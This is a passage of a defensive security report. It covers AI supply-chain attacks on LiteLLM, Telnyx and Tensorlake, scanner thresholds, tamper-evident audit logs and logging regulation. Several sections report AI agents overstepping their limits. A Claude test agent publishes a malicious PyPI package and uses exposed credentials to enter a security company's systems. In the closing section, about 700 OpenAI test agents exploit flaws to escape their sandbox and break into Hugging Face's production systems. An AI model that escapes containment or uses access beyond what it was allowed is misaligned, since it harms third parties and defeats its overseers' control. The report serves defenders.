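Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, discovered the attack because the malware had a bug. According to FutureSearch's minute-by-minute account, *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), a plugin in McMahon's code editor downloaded version 1.82.8 at 10:58. Each Python process that the malware started ran the `.pth` file again, which started another process, until the laptop had about 11,000 of them and became extremely slow.

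McMahon forced a reboot at 11:09 and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to investigate. Its first diagnosis was that the processes came from a runaway loop in its own tools, not malware. McMahon kept asking, and it found the malicious file at 11:40. By 11:58, McMahon had confirmed in an isolated container that PyPI was still serving the file, and had emailed PyPI.

FutureSearch's own project had pinned an older, safe version of LiteLLM, but the plugin had not. An inventory should therefore include developers' tools as well as the product's dependencies.

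Automatic monitoring could have used several signals. Neither malicious version had a matching release on GitHub, and the attackers had registered the domain that received data from version 1.82.8 just one day earlier. Snyk also suggests checking whether a package installs a `.pth` file containing suspicious commands, but no widely used add-on for pip, Python's standard installer, did this automatically.

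The attackers also tried to slow the response. Starting at 12:44, they flooded the public GitHub discussion of the attack with 88 comments from 73 accounts in 102 seconds. They then used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close the discussion. Attackers who control a project can suppress warnings on its page, so it is important to report the package to the registry as well.

### How long the March releases were available

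LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) put the exposure window at about 40 minutes, while FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* put it at 46. Snyk reported about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine.

| Source | Length of exposure | Implied end (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | About 11:19 |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 11:25 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 13:11 |
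| Snyk | About 3 hours | About 13:38 |

PyPI's figure is the most reliable, because PyPI carried out the quarantine. The two shorter figures can't be right, since McMahon downloaded the malicious version from PyPI at 11:58. PyPI reports that the first warning arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39, that is 11:58, when McMahon sent the email. Snyk gives only an approximate time for the quarantine, and the remaining difference of about 27 minutes may be due to when outsiders noticed the quarantine.

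The disagreement matters to anyone checking old builds, because a company that relied on the 40-minute figure would wrongly clear a build that installed LiteLLM at 12:30. LiteLLM's notice did advise people to check installations made as late as 16:00, which was much safer than using its estimate of the window.

The shorter window also explains why the download counts differ. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions but stopped counting at 11:25. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the full period, or about 780 a minute.

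Neither number is a count of victims. About 31% of the downloads that FutureSearch counted were of version 1.82.7, whose malicious code ran only if a program imported the proxy server. FutureSearch treated each of the 23,142 pip downloads of version 1.82.8 as a separate infected environment, but people can download a package without installing it, and one build system may download it repeatedly.

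Pinned dependencies protected LiteLLM's official Docker image, but many other projects lacked this protection. FutureSearch found that 2,054 (88%) of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depended directly on LiteLLM allowed at least one of the malicious versions. PyPI estimates that people normally installed LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and infers that 40–50% of installations fetched the latest version automatically.

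### October: minutes to detect, hours to remove

LiteLLM was compromised again on 21 October. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that this time its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, 1.107.0. A customer who checked only for a valid signature from LiteLLM would have accepted it.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's final analysis of the cause, which replaced a mistaken early account. On 27 May, a file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM system went into a public repository. An alert led the team to mark the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used it to enter the system and steal a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner.

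The attacker then obtained tokens for two engineers. LiteLLM had recently relaxed a rule that required approval from an account locked to a particular device, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the malicious release and the other to approve it. The dwell time in LiteLLM's systems was 11 days.

TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security companies found the malware within six minutes of the release. But according to the cloud security company Wiz, PyPI didn't quarantine the package until 13:20 UTC, 101 minutes after its release at 11:39. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) gives the quarantine time as 13:23 UTC.

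Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. If they were evenly spread over time, about 2,900 occurred in the first six minutes and 46,000 afterwards. Detecting the attack in three minutes instead of six would have prevented at most about 3% of the downloads, even with immediate removal. Cutting the time from release to removal to 30 minutes would have prevented about 70%.

Removing the package from PyPI didn't end the exposure either, because the malicious Docker images stayed on Docker Hub until 14:20, almost an hour longer. In March, pinning had kept the malware out of the official image, but in October the official image was itself malicious. Customers whose systems specified an older image by its hash were safe, while those who requested the image labelled "latest" could receive the malware.

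Help Net Security reports that the image's build record named the source repository as "Berri-AI/litellm", with a hyphen that isn't in the real name, "BerriAI/litellm". An automatic comparison with the expected name could also have rejected the image, provided that LiteLLM's genuine images recorded the name correctly.

The download rate was about 485 a minute in October, compared with 780 in March, even though LiteLLM had become more popular. More customers may have pinned versions or added waiting periods, but the evidence for this is weak because the counts come from different sources and cover different parts of the day.

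### Comparing the 2026 cases

Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) identified malware in version 0.5.144 of a package for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolated environments. The malware ran during installation on the developer's own machine, outside that isolation. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers detected the malicious version about 11 minutes after its release and that the package averaged about 12,000 downloads a week.

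There are 10,080 minutes in a week, so an even rate would give:

12,000 ÷ 10,080 × 11 ≈ 13 downloads before detection

The true number could be lower if many users had pinned an older version, or higher if the release came at a busy time. The estimate covers only downloads up to detection, and each further hour before removal would add about 71 more at the same rate.

At its average rate in March, LiteLLM would have been downloaded about 8,600 times in the same 11 minutes. Detection speed alone is therefore a poor measure of harm. A registry could reasonably review the most popular packages fastest, and a company could do the same for the packages it installs most often.

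The package that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published during a test, mentioned in the first section, was new and had no established users. The agent uploaded it to PyPI after finding setup instructions that named a nonexistent package. SC Media reports that it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. This system count is more useful than a download count because it includes only systems where the code ran.

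| Malicious release | Time to first report or detection | Time to removal | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 1 hour 19 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 downloads |
| Telnyx, March | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes | — |
| Claude test agent's package | — | About 1 hour | Ran on 15 systems |
| Tensorlake, October | About 11 minutes | — | About 13 downloads before detection (estimate) |
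| LiteLLM, October (PyPI only) | Within 6 minutes | About 1 hour 41 minutes | About 49,000 downloads |

The detection times are not fully comparable, because those for the March cases are measured to the first report PyPI received and those for October to a security company's discovery. The sample is also biased towards attacks that somebody found, so the average for all malicious releases could be much longer.

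Automation didn't guarantee a quick removal. PyPI automatically quarantined Telnyx, a package for a communications service, after reports from people it trusts. This took 1 hour 57 minutes from the first report, 45 minutes longer than the equivalent step for LiteLLM. Presumably the delay came from waiting for enough trusted reports to trigger the quarantine, rather than from carrying it out.

### Why the harm continues after removal

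Quarantining a package doesn't revoke the credentials it has already stolen. The compromise of Trivy on 19 March led to the compromise of LiteLLM on 24 March, and the attackers published the malicious Telnyx release on 27 March. Akamai reports that a ransomware group then announced a partnership with TeamPCP, which created a possible use for any stolen credentials that still worked.

Stolen data can also resurface months later. In August, the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive from the March LiteLLM attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security. Each of these companies had reason to check whether its old keys still worked, although a link to a domain doesn't prove that attackers entered the company's systems.

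The Vanguard USA reports that within about four and a half hours of the October attack, criminals were testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use at the victims' expense. A company that cancelled its keys the next morning would have been too late to prevent this.

The malware may also remain on the machine. In March it tried to install a program that checked for new instructions every five minutes, and October's version checked every hour. Installing a safe version of LiteLLM might not remove that program, so responders should rebuild the affected environment and replace the keys from a clean computer.

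Even the order of these steps can matter. Mishcon de Reya warns that the Tensorlake malware could, in some circumstances, wipe a user's home directory if someone cancelled a stolen GitHub token. Responders should stop the infected machine first, then cancel its tokens from another computer straight away, because waiting several days would give the attacker more time to use them.

### Why most alerts can be false

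Malicious releases are rare, so even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 releases are malicious, and a scanner detects 99% of malicious releases but also flags 1% of harmless ones:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- share of alerts that are real: 9.9 ÷ 1,010 ≈ 1%

Staff would have to examine about 1,010 alerts to find the 10 real ones. Detecting 100% of malicious releases would barely change this. Reducing false alarms would help far more:

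| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

PyPI receives about 700–800 new projects a day. A scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag seven or eight of them, which a small team could probably handle. But LiteLLM, Telnyx and Tensorlake were all established packages, so a scanner also has to check every new version of existing projects.

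### How accurate scanners are in practice

The scanners found the October attack within six minutes, which is good evidence that they are fast. Measuring their accuracy would require knowing how many other attacks they missed and how many harmless releases they flagged.

False alarms can be even more common in practice than in the example above. As described earlier, only about one in 190 of the flagged agent skills that Holzbauer and colleagues rechecked still looked suspicious, compared with one in 100 in the example.

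Adding a different kind of check can reduce false alarms. In the search by Liu and colleagues, only 3.7% of the skills selected by pattern matching were confirmed as malicious. Running the candidates in isolation raised that share to 21% and cut the number needing manual review by 82%. The number of malicious skills this extra step missed is harder to measure, because any that behaved normally in the test would have dropped off the list.

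The PickleBall test measured both detection and false alarms for model files, but PickleBall is a restricted loader, so its figures don't apply to ordinary scanners. Kellas and colleagues got two models past leading scanners, which proves that those scanners had gaps, but two specially designed attacks can't establish an overall detection rate.

A company choosing a scanner should therefore test it on its own packages and models, and measure both rates. The scanner would have to catch about 300 malicious samples without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it detects at least 99% of attacks (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). The samples should come from many separate campaigns, because 300 renamed copies of one program amount to one test. They should also be newer than the scanner's latest update, or the test may measure only how well it detects known malware.

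### When the scanner is the way in

Scanners are attractive targets because they often run automatically and can read much of the system they inspect. After attackers compromised the Trivy scanner, LiteLLM's pipeline ran their code in the same environment as its publishing token, so the attackers didn't need to evade it.

In the Claude test, another scanner installed the agent's malicious package and exposed credentials, which the agent then used to enter a security company's systems. Running a suspicious package can reveal behaviour that reading its code would miss, but scanners need the same isolation as the programs that process outside datasets.

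A company should also pin the scanner's version and run the scanner in a separate job from the one that publishes releases. If LiteLLM had run Trivy in a separate job, the malicious Trivy code could still have read the source code, but it would not have found a publishing token.

Manual checks can be dangerous for the same reason. LiteLLM's March notice told users to check their version with `pip show litellm`. But pip is a Python program, so running it in an affected environment could start the malware again. TecnoAndroid gives the same warning about the October release. It is safer to inspect the files from outside the affected environment, using a tool that doesn't start its copy of Python.

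### What an alert threshold costs

Most scanners can be made more or less sensitive. A more sensitive setting finds more attacks but creates more work, and too much work can delay the response to real attacks.

Suppose a security team receives 10,000 releases a day for ten days, and 10 of the 100,000 are malicious. Each alert takes 15 minutes to examine, so one analyst can handle 32 in an eight-hour day. The accuracy figures are invented.

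| Setting | Malicious releases detected | Harmless releases flagged | Alerts a day | Real attacks one analyst examines the same day, over the ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 1% | 101 | About 3 |
| Strict | 80% | 0.05% | 6 | 8 |

The sensitive setting flags about two more attacks than the strict one. But one analyst who picks its alerts at random can examine only about a third of them each day, and so reaches about three of the ten attacks in time. With the strict setting, the analyst reaches eight. The team would need four analysts to benefit from the sensitive setting.

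Automatic action can remove this bottleneck, but the right threshold depends on what the action costs. If *p* is the probability that an alert is real, acting is worthwhile when:

*p* × loss avoided > (1 − *p*) × cost of acting on a false alarm

The earlier risk table lists a $300,000 loss from a package attack, and this example assumes that acting on a real alert would prevent all of it. If delaying a harmless update for a day costs $50, an automatic delay is worthwhile when at least one alert in about 6,000 is real. If shutting down the customer assistant costs $20,000, at least about 7% of alerts should be real before a shutdown is worthwhile. An alert with a 1% chance of being real therefore justifies delaying an update, but not shutting down the assistant.

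If a team had responded to the March attack on LiteLLM with a rule that flagged `.pth` files containing that attack's commands, the rule would have missed the October attack. According to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026), October's `.pth` file contained only the line `import cook`, which loaded malicious code from another file. A rule that flagged every new `.pth` file with executable code would have caught both attacks, but it would also have flagged some harmless packages. If each false alarm caused only a short delay while somebody checked, the broader rule would probably be worth using.

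## Audit logs and how much of an attack they can reconstruct

When an alert turns out to be real, staff rely mainly on audit logs to reconstruct the attack. In a 2026 study that replayed seven supply-chain attacks, the logs held traces of every break-in and every outgoing transfer of stolen data, but they recorded fewer than half of the attackers' searches and thefts on the machines. Logs are therefore good for identifying affected machines but much weaker for establishing what an attacker saw there.

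### What to record

| Event | What to record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a package or skill | Exact version, file hash, machine, build job | Which systems received the malicious version? |
| Loading a model or dataset | File hash, source, program that loaded it | Which answers or training runs used the altered file? |
| Building and publishing | Who started and approved the job, source version, caches written and restored, hash of the output | Did this release come from the approved code? |
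| Using a credential | The key's identifier (never the key itself), user or job, address, action | What did the attacker do with the stolen key? |
| Connecting to an outside server | Process, destination, time, bytes sent and received | Which machines sent data out? |
| An agent calling a tool | Tool and skill version, arguments, user or task, whether the call was allowed | What did the agent do, and for whom? |

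Logs need to include hashes because the same name can refer to different files. During the October attack on LiteLLM, the image labelled "latest" was malicious for a few hours and safe before and after. A company that had logged only the label would have to use the time of each download to work out which image it got.

The row on building includes caches because of the TanStack attack. The malicious code change and the malicious releases came from different jobs, hours apart, and only a cache entry connected them. An investigator could connect the two jobs in one search if logs recorded which job wrote each cache entry and which job restored it.

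Agents should not be able to edit the logs of their actions. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that runs on a separate machine, decides whether an agent may use a tool, and adds every decision to its own log. Logging refusals is useful because a series of them may be the first sign that a skill is attempting something it shouldn't.

### Joining records from different systems

Suppose the network log shows that a build server sent 3 MB to an unfamiliar address at 11:02. If 12 jobs were running on the server at the time, an investigator with only this log can't tell which one sent the data. If the log also includes the ID of the process that opened the connection, the investigator can trace that process to the job that started it, and then find the packages that job installed.

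Each step in reconstructing an attack depends on an identifier that appears in two logs, such as a process number, job number, key identifier or request number. Some of these identifiers can repeat. Operating systems reuse process numbers, for example, so a record should also include the machine and the time the process started.

Investigators also need accurate clocks to put events in the right order. Suppose the job installed the malicious package at 11:01, but the machine that logged the installation had a clock running three minutes fast. The log would show the installation at 11:04, two minutes after the connection it caused, and an investigator might wrongly clear the package. The White House budget office's current logging rules for US civilian agencies, issued in May as *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), therefore require agencies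 to synchronise their clocks to a designated time source.

CISA published detailed guidance to accompany those rules in August. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, the guidance warns that a log source can be fully connected and still be useless in an incident. Its records may arrive too late, lack important details or have unreliable timestamps, or software may have reduced them to summaries from which an analyst can't recover the original records.

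### Making tampering visible

An attacker who gets into the logging system can delete or change the evidence. A hash chain makes such changes visible by including the previous record's hash in each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ means joining two pieces of text, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Take a log with three records:

1. Job 882 installed the text-splitting package, so h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ record₁).
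2. Key K7 read 5,000 customer records, so h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ record₂).
3. Job 883 started, so h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ record₃).

If the attacker changes "5,000" to "5" in the second record, the record's recalculated hash no longer matches the stored h₂. If the attacker also replaces h₂, the stored h₃ no longer matches. Deleting the second record also breaks the chain. The checking program in *aiAuthZ* starts from the first record, reports the first break, and distinguishes a missing record from an altered one.

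But hashes are quick to calculate, so an attacker who can rewrite the whole log can change the second record, recalculate h₂ and every later hash, and leave a chain that passes every check. Cutting records off the end is even easier, because the shorter chain is still valid.

The company can detect both tricks if it regularly copies the latest hash to a place the attacker can't reach, such as write-once cloud storage in a separate account. If the attacker then rewrites earlier records, the copied hash will no longer appear in the right place in the chain. With hourly copies, the attacker can alter at most the last hour's records unnoticed.

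A company that keeps both the log and the copied hashes could still alter both without being detected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about any log that the operator runs alone. It proposes storing the hashes on a blockchain, but notes that trusted timestamps or transparency logs could give similar protection. For a company worried mainly about intruders, locked storage in a separate account is simpler and probably enough.

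A transparency log is a public log that its operator can only add to. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It arranges the hashes of these records in a Merkle tree instead of a chain. The operator hashes each record, then keeps combining the hashes in pairs and hashing each pair until a single root hash remains.

The tree greatly reduces the work of checking. To prove that one record is among a million, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, one for each level, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. The operator can also prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's records unchanged. Outsiders who save the root hashes can compare them, so an operator who showed different histories to different people would risk being caught.

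If a registry kept such a log of releases, maintainers could monitor it for releases they hadn't made. In March, this could have alerted LiteLLM's team to the versions that the attackers uploaded directly to PyPI, but only if a person or program was monitoring the log.

None of these methods ensures that a record is true. An attacker who controls a machine can stop it from logging or make it log false information, and the chain will preserve the result. Machines should therefore send records elsewhere as soon as they create them, and the company should treat it as an alert if a machine suddenly stops sending them.

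### Retention, cost and secrets

Investigators may need logs from well before an intrusion began. In October, an attacker was in LiteLLM's systems for 11 days, which 30 days of logs would have covered. But the master key had been public since 27 May, so the team would have needed 147 days of logs to check whether anybody else had used it.

Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026) reports that the US government tightened its logging rules in 2021, after several agencies lacked the logs they needed to investigate incidents such as the SolarWinds supply-chain attack. Vought later withdrew those rules because keeping vast amounts of data without a clear use had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

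The replacement rules require agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Analysts can use searchable logs immediately, but somebody has to fetch retrievable ones from an archive first. Suppose a company produces 100 GB of logs a day, and that a gigabyte costs 50 cents a month in searchable storage and 2 cents in an archive. Keeping a full year of logs searchable would cost about $18,250 a month. Moving the older half to the archive would cut this to about $9,500.

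CISA also recommends a third kind of storage, which nobody can alter, for records that may be needed as evidence. Installation, publishing and credential records are good candidates because they are small and hard to replace.

Keeping logs longer also gives a thief more to steal. Commands often contain passwords, and an agent's tool calls may contain customers' messages or medical details. Programs should remove secrets before writing a record, because a secret copied into several archives is hard to erase.

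A system can erase personal data from a log without breaking the hash chain if the log is designed for it. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers each decision and a hash of the content, while the content is stored in a separate encrypted field. When the retention period ends, the system can clear that field and add a record that it did so. The chain still verifies, and the decision stays on record. If the content is easy to guess, such as a phone number, someone could check guesses against the remaining hash. To prevent this, a system can include a random value in the hash and delete that value along with the content.

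Analysts can also join records after the names in them have been replaced. The researchers who replayed the seven attacks replaced each user and machine name with a hash of the name and a secret value. The same name always produced the same hash, so records about one person still matched across logs.

### Replaying seven attacks

In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026), Tan, Brierley and colleagues built a test network of Windows and Linux machines. They re-created seven attacks based on real incidents or documented techniques, using real malicious software for five of them. Meanwhile, simulated employees browsed the web, copied files and installed updates. The resulting dataset, SynthChain, contains about 590,000 events. Through manual checks, the researchers linked 2,919 of these events, about one in 200, to the attacks.

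The researchers then tried to reconstruct each attack automatically. They chose broad stages that an investigator would expect to find: installing something, signing in, downloading more code, connecting to an outside server, and sending data out. Six of the attacks had four expected stages and the backdoored model had three, making 27 in total. The researchers used simple rules, such as keyword searches, to look for each stage in the logs.

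The table gives the number of stages found. A dash means that the researchers had no suitable source or pair to test.

| Attack | Best single source | Best pair of sources | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Python package with code hidden in an image | 1 of 4 | — | 1 of 4 |
| Fake Python package that restarts with the computer | 2 of 4 | — | 3 of 4 |
| npm package that runs several scripts at once | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
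| Two npm packages that work in sequence | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Altered installer, based on the 3CX attack | — | — | 1 of 4 |
| Stolen build-pipeline credentials | 1 of 4 | — | 1 of 4 |
| Backdoored AI model | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Total | 9 of 23 (39%) | 7 of 11 (64%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |

The totals cover different attacks, so they are not directly comparable. On the six attacks with a single-source result, all sources together found 12 of 23 stages (52%), and the best single source found 9.

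Tan and colleagues report that combining two sources improves reconstruction about 1.6-fold, but that figure compares results from three attacks with results from six. On the same three attacks, the best single source revealed five of 11 stages and the best pair revealed seven, a 1.4-fold improvement based on two extra stages. All the sources together also revealed seven. A company with a limited budget might therefore do well with two complementary sources, such as a network log and a system log.

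However, a defender would have to choose log sources in advance. The researchers picked the table's "best" source separately for each attack, after seeing the results. The average single source revealed only 26% of the attack stages.

Linking the stages in sequence was even harder. A link counted as fully connected if a short trail of shared identifiers led from one stage to the next, and none of the eight links met this standard. In four cases, the later stage followed 2 to 40 minutes after the earlier one, which made a connection plausible. In the other four, the gap ranged from 1.8 to 144.8 hours.

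The logs contained more evidence than these results suggest. The researchers searched the raw records for the 14 missing stages and found usable evidence of ten that the rules had missed. The evidence for the other four was ambiguous. Rules that detected all ten would have raised the total from 48% to 85%. But the researchers knew what had happened and where to look, so a real investigator would probably recover fewer stages.

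In the image attack, for example, the rules detected only the installation. But the connection log showed Python opening SSH connections, which normally come from a dedicated program. Python had also received 274 MB while sending only 2.3 MB, and all 73 Python processes had started from the malicious package's folder. An experienced analyst who joined the process and network records could have followed most of the attack.

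The study's figures on false leads conflict. In its main results, the rules labelled no irrelevant stages when they used several sources. But in its account of the backdoored model, adding more sources produced two wrong stages alongside the two right ones.

Combining stages can nevertheless reduce the false alarms discussed in the previous section. When the researchers looked only for installations or downloads, they flagged 74 periods of harmless activity as suspicious. Also requiring signs of a later stage cut these false alarms to 21 and still flagged at least one period in every attack.

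### What attackers do without leaving a trace

Tan and colleagues also listed 47 individual actions by the attackers and looked for evidence of each. They found at least one trace of 37.

| Type of action | Left a trace |
|---|---|
| Getting in, running code, staying in and hiding | 19 of 19 |
| Connecting to the attacker's server | 6 of 6 |
| Sending data out | 6 of 6 |
| Exploring the system | 2 of 6 |
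| Collecting data | 4 of 9 |
| Stealing credentials | 0 of 1 |

The logs showed all 31 actions in the first three rows, which the researchers call infrastructure, but only six of the 16 in the last three, known as post-exploitation. Nine of the ten actions that the logs missed took place entirely in memory, through a program the attacker already controlled, and encryption hid the tenth.

A company can therefore see that data left a machine without knowing which data. It should usually assume that the attacker took every key and file the malicious program could read, and replace those keys. Giving programs only the permissions they need (least privilege) reduces how much the attacker could have taken and makes recovery easier.

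Logs kept by the systems that hold the data can record some of what an infected machine's own logs miss. An attacker may copy a customer database using commands that exist only in the infected machine's memory, but the database can still record the request.

The backdoored model left traces only because its backdoor opened a network connection. Only the network log showed the connection and the data theft, and the model's arrival went unnoticed. A backdoor that only changed the model's answers, like the one Souly and colleagues trained, would look like normal operation in these logs. To investigate such a backdoor, the company would need the hash of the model that produced each answer, and probably the questions and answers too.

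The study covered only seven attacks and left out compromises of package registries, including takeovers of maintainers' accounts, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the difference between 31 of 31 and six of 16 is much too large to be due to chance, and it has a clear technical cause.

### The 2023 Microsoft email intrusion

The best-known case of a customer's logs exposing an attack on its supplier is the 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud email service, which didn't involve AI. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, describes how hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key. The key and a flaw in Microsoft's checks let them forge the tokens that prove who a user is and open almost any mailbox in the service. They entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more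 than 500 individuals, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

The State Department detected the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, on 15 and 16 June 2023. It could do so because it paid for a premium licence that included a log of every access to a mailbox. Its staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when an unusual application read someone's email. The rule had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft.

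The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that buying the log would not have been enough. Few organisations analysed it in detail, while the State Department's team had spent three years dealing with suspicious mailbox access. The log's effect can't be separated from the team's, because few if any other victims had bought the log.

The intrusion continued after it was detected. Microsoft cancelled the stolen key on 24 June, eight days after the State Department's warning. According to the Board, the hackers accessed six more of the department's accounts between 21 and 24 June.

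Victims without the premium log could reconstruct much less of the attack. Microsoft switched it on for the Commerce Department afterward, but the log recorded only new activity, so the department couldn't fully examine what had already happened. Microsoft first dated the hackers' access to Commerce's data to 21 June, but records it provided later showed that access began on 6 June. British investigators also lacked logs of earlier activity, so they couldn't confirm Microsoft's account of it.

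Short log retention made it harder to date the start of the attack. Microsoft gave the date as 15 May, but logs were normally kept for only 30 days, and the Board heard that the attack may have started earlier. Microsoft also could not explain how the hackers got the key. It considered 46 hypotheses and published a likely cause, then admitted that it had found no evidence for it. The question was still unanswered when the Board finished its review nine months later.

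Lawmakers criticised Microsoft for charging extra for security logs, and CIO Dive reports that the company agreed in July 2023 to provide enhanced logging for free. A company choosing an AI supplier should ask which logs it gets by default and how long the supplier keeps them, because paying for more logging after an attack won't recover earlier records.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026), these logs must cover risks and modifications to the system, monitoring after it goes on sale, and its everyday operation. The logs must be kept for at least six months.

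This duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment, education, migration and biometrics
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that already fall under EU safety laws

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendment is in force. The customer-support assistant in this report's example probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the three categories don't specifically mention package installations, build jobs or publishing keys, so a company could plausibly comply and still be unable to trace a malicious package.

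The US rules already apply, but only to federal civilian agencies and systems that others run for them. The deadlines depend on when CISA published its guidance, which *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) gives as 20 August 2026. Agencies had to submit a logging plan by 18 November and must then reach three levels in turn.

| Deadline | Share of assets in the inventory | Share of inventory with logs | Implied share of all assets with logs | Minimum retention at this level |
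|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2026 (Level 1) | 70% | 50% | 35% | 6 months retrievable |
| 16 February 2027 (Level 2) | 80% | 80% | 64% | 12 months retrievable |
| 6 July 2027 (Level 3) | 90% | 90% | 81% | 12 months retrievable, 3 of them searchable |

The fourth column is the product of the second and third. An agency could reach Level 3 with no usable logs from 19% of its machines and programs, and an attacker needs only one of them. The retention column is less strict than the memo's general requirement to keep logs searchable for six months, so agencies should plan for six months.

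At Level 3, agencies must also hash their logs regularly, but the memo doesn't require them to store the hashes separately from the logs. The memo's minimum list of what to log covers identities, network addresses, changes to data and changes of privilege. It doesn't include model loads or agent tool calls, so an agency that uses AI has to add those to its own plan. After a suspected compromise, an agency must give its logs to CISA and the FBI on request, as far as the law allows.

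### What logging adds by itself

Logging by itself mainly reduces the loss per attack in the risk formula from earlier. With logs, the company can replace the right keys, inform the right customers and restore a version from before the first malicious event. If the logs also link training runs to dataset hashes, it can retrain only the models that used a poisoned dataset.

The four risks in the earlier table add up to an expected loss of $112,000 a year. If good logs reduced the loss from every attack by a fifth, they would save about $22,000 a year. The one-fifth reduction is an assumption, because no study appears to have measured it for AI supply chains, and the attack frequencies are also very uncertain.

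Logs can also serve as evidence, for example when a company has to show a customer that an attacker never used its key. This works only if the logs cover the relevant system and period.

Logging prevents an attack only when a person or an automatic rule acts on a record in time. LiteLLM's alert about its exposed master key did not help because nobody cancelled the key. The State Department's team, by contrast, used a rule to monitor the log, and staff followed up on the alerts.

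A company can measure how useful its logs are by running a drill. One employee installs a harmless package in a randomly chosen build job and has it read a fake key and send a test message to an outside server. A week later, colleagues who don't know the details use the logs to try to identify the job, the key, the destination and the time. The company records how many of the actions they find, how many they get wrong and how long it takes.

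One drill can reveal a missing log, but measuring a success rate takes many more. If the team fully reconstructs 18 of 20 drills, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 68% to 99%. The drills should use different machines and attack routes, including agents and model files, or the result will apply only to the systems the team knows well.

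## What each defence did in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies published detailed accounts, so the three defences can be judged separately. Weak design let the agents get in and spread. OpenAI's monitoring had raised alarms weeks earlier, but staff allowed the tests to continue. Logs helped Hugging Face find out what the agents had done and which keys to replace, though they didn't stop the attack.

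### From a test to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access and could install software only through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran as an internal store of packages.

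The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, and searched Hugging Face for material about the benchmark. They uploaded malicious datasets using access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Hugging Face's servers processed these datasets automatically, which exposed secrets to the agents and later let them run commands on the servers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents took part and coordinated through an improvised message board inside Artifactory.

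The table combines both companies' accounts. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, and around this time an OpenAI team notices disallowed access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of Artifactory |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to the evaluation, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | An alert about an outage leads staff to the takeover, and they begin partial fixes |
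| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives the agents its internal settings |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
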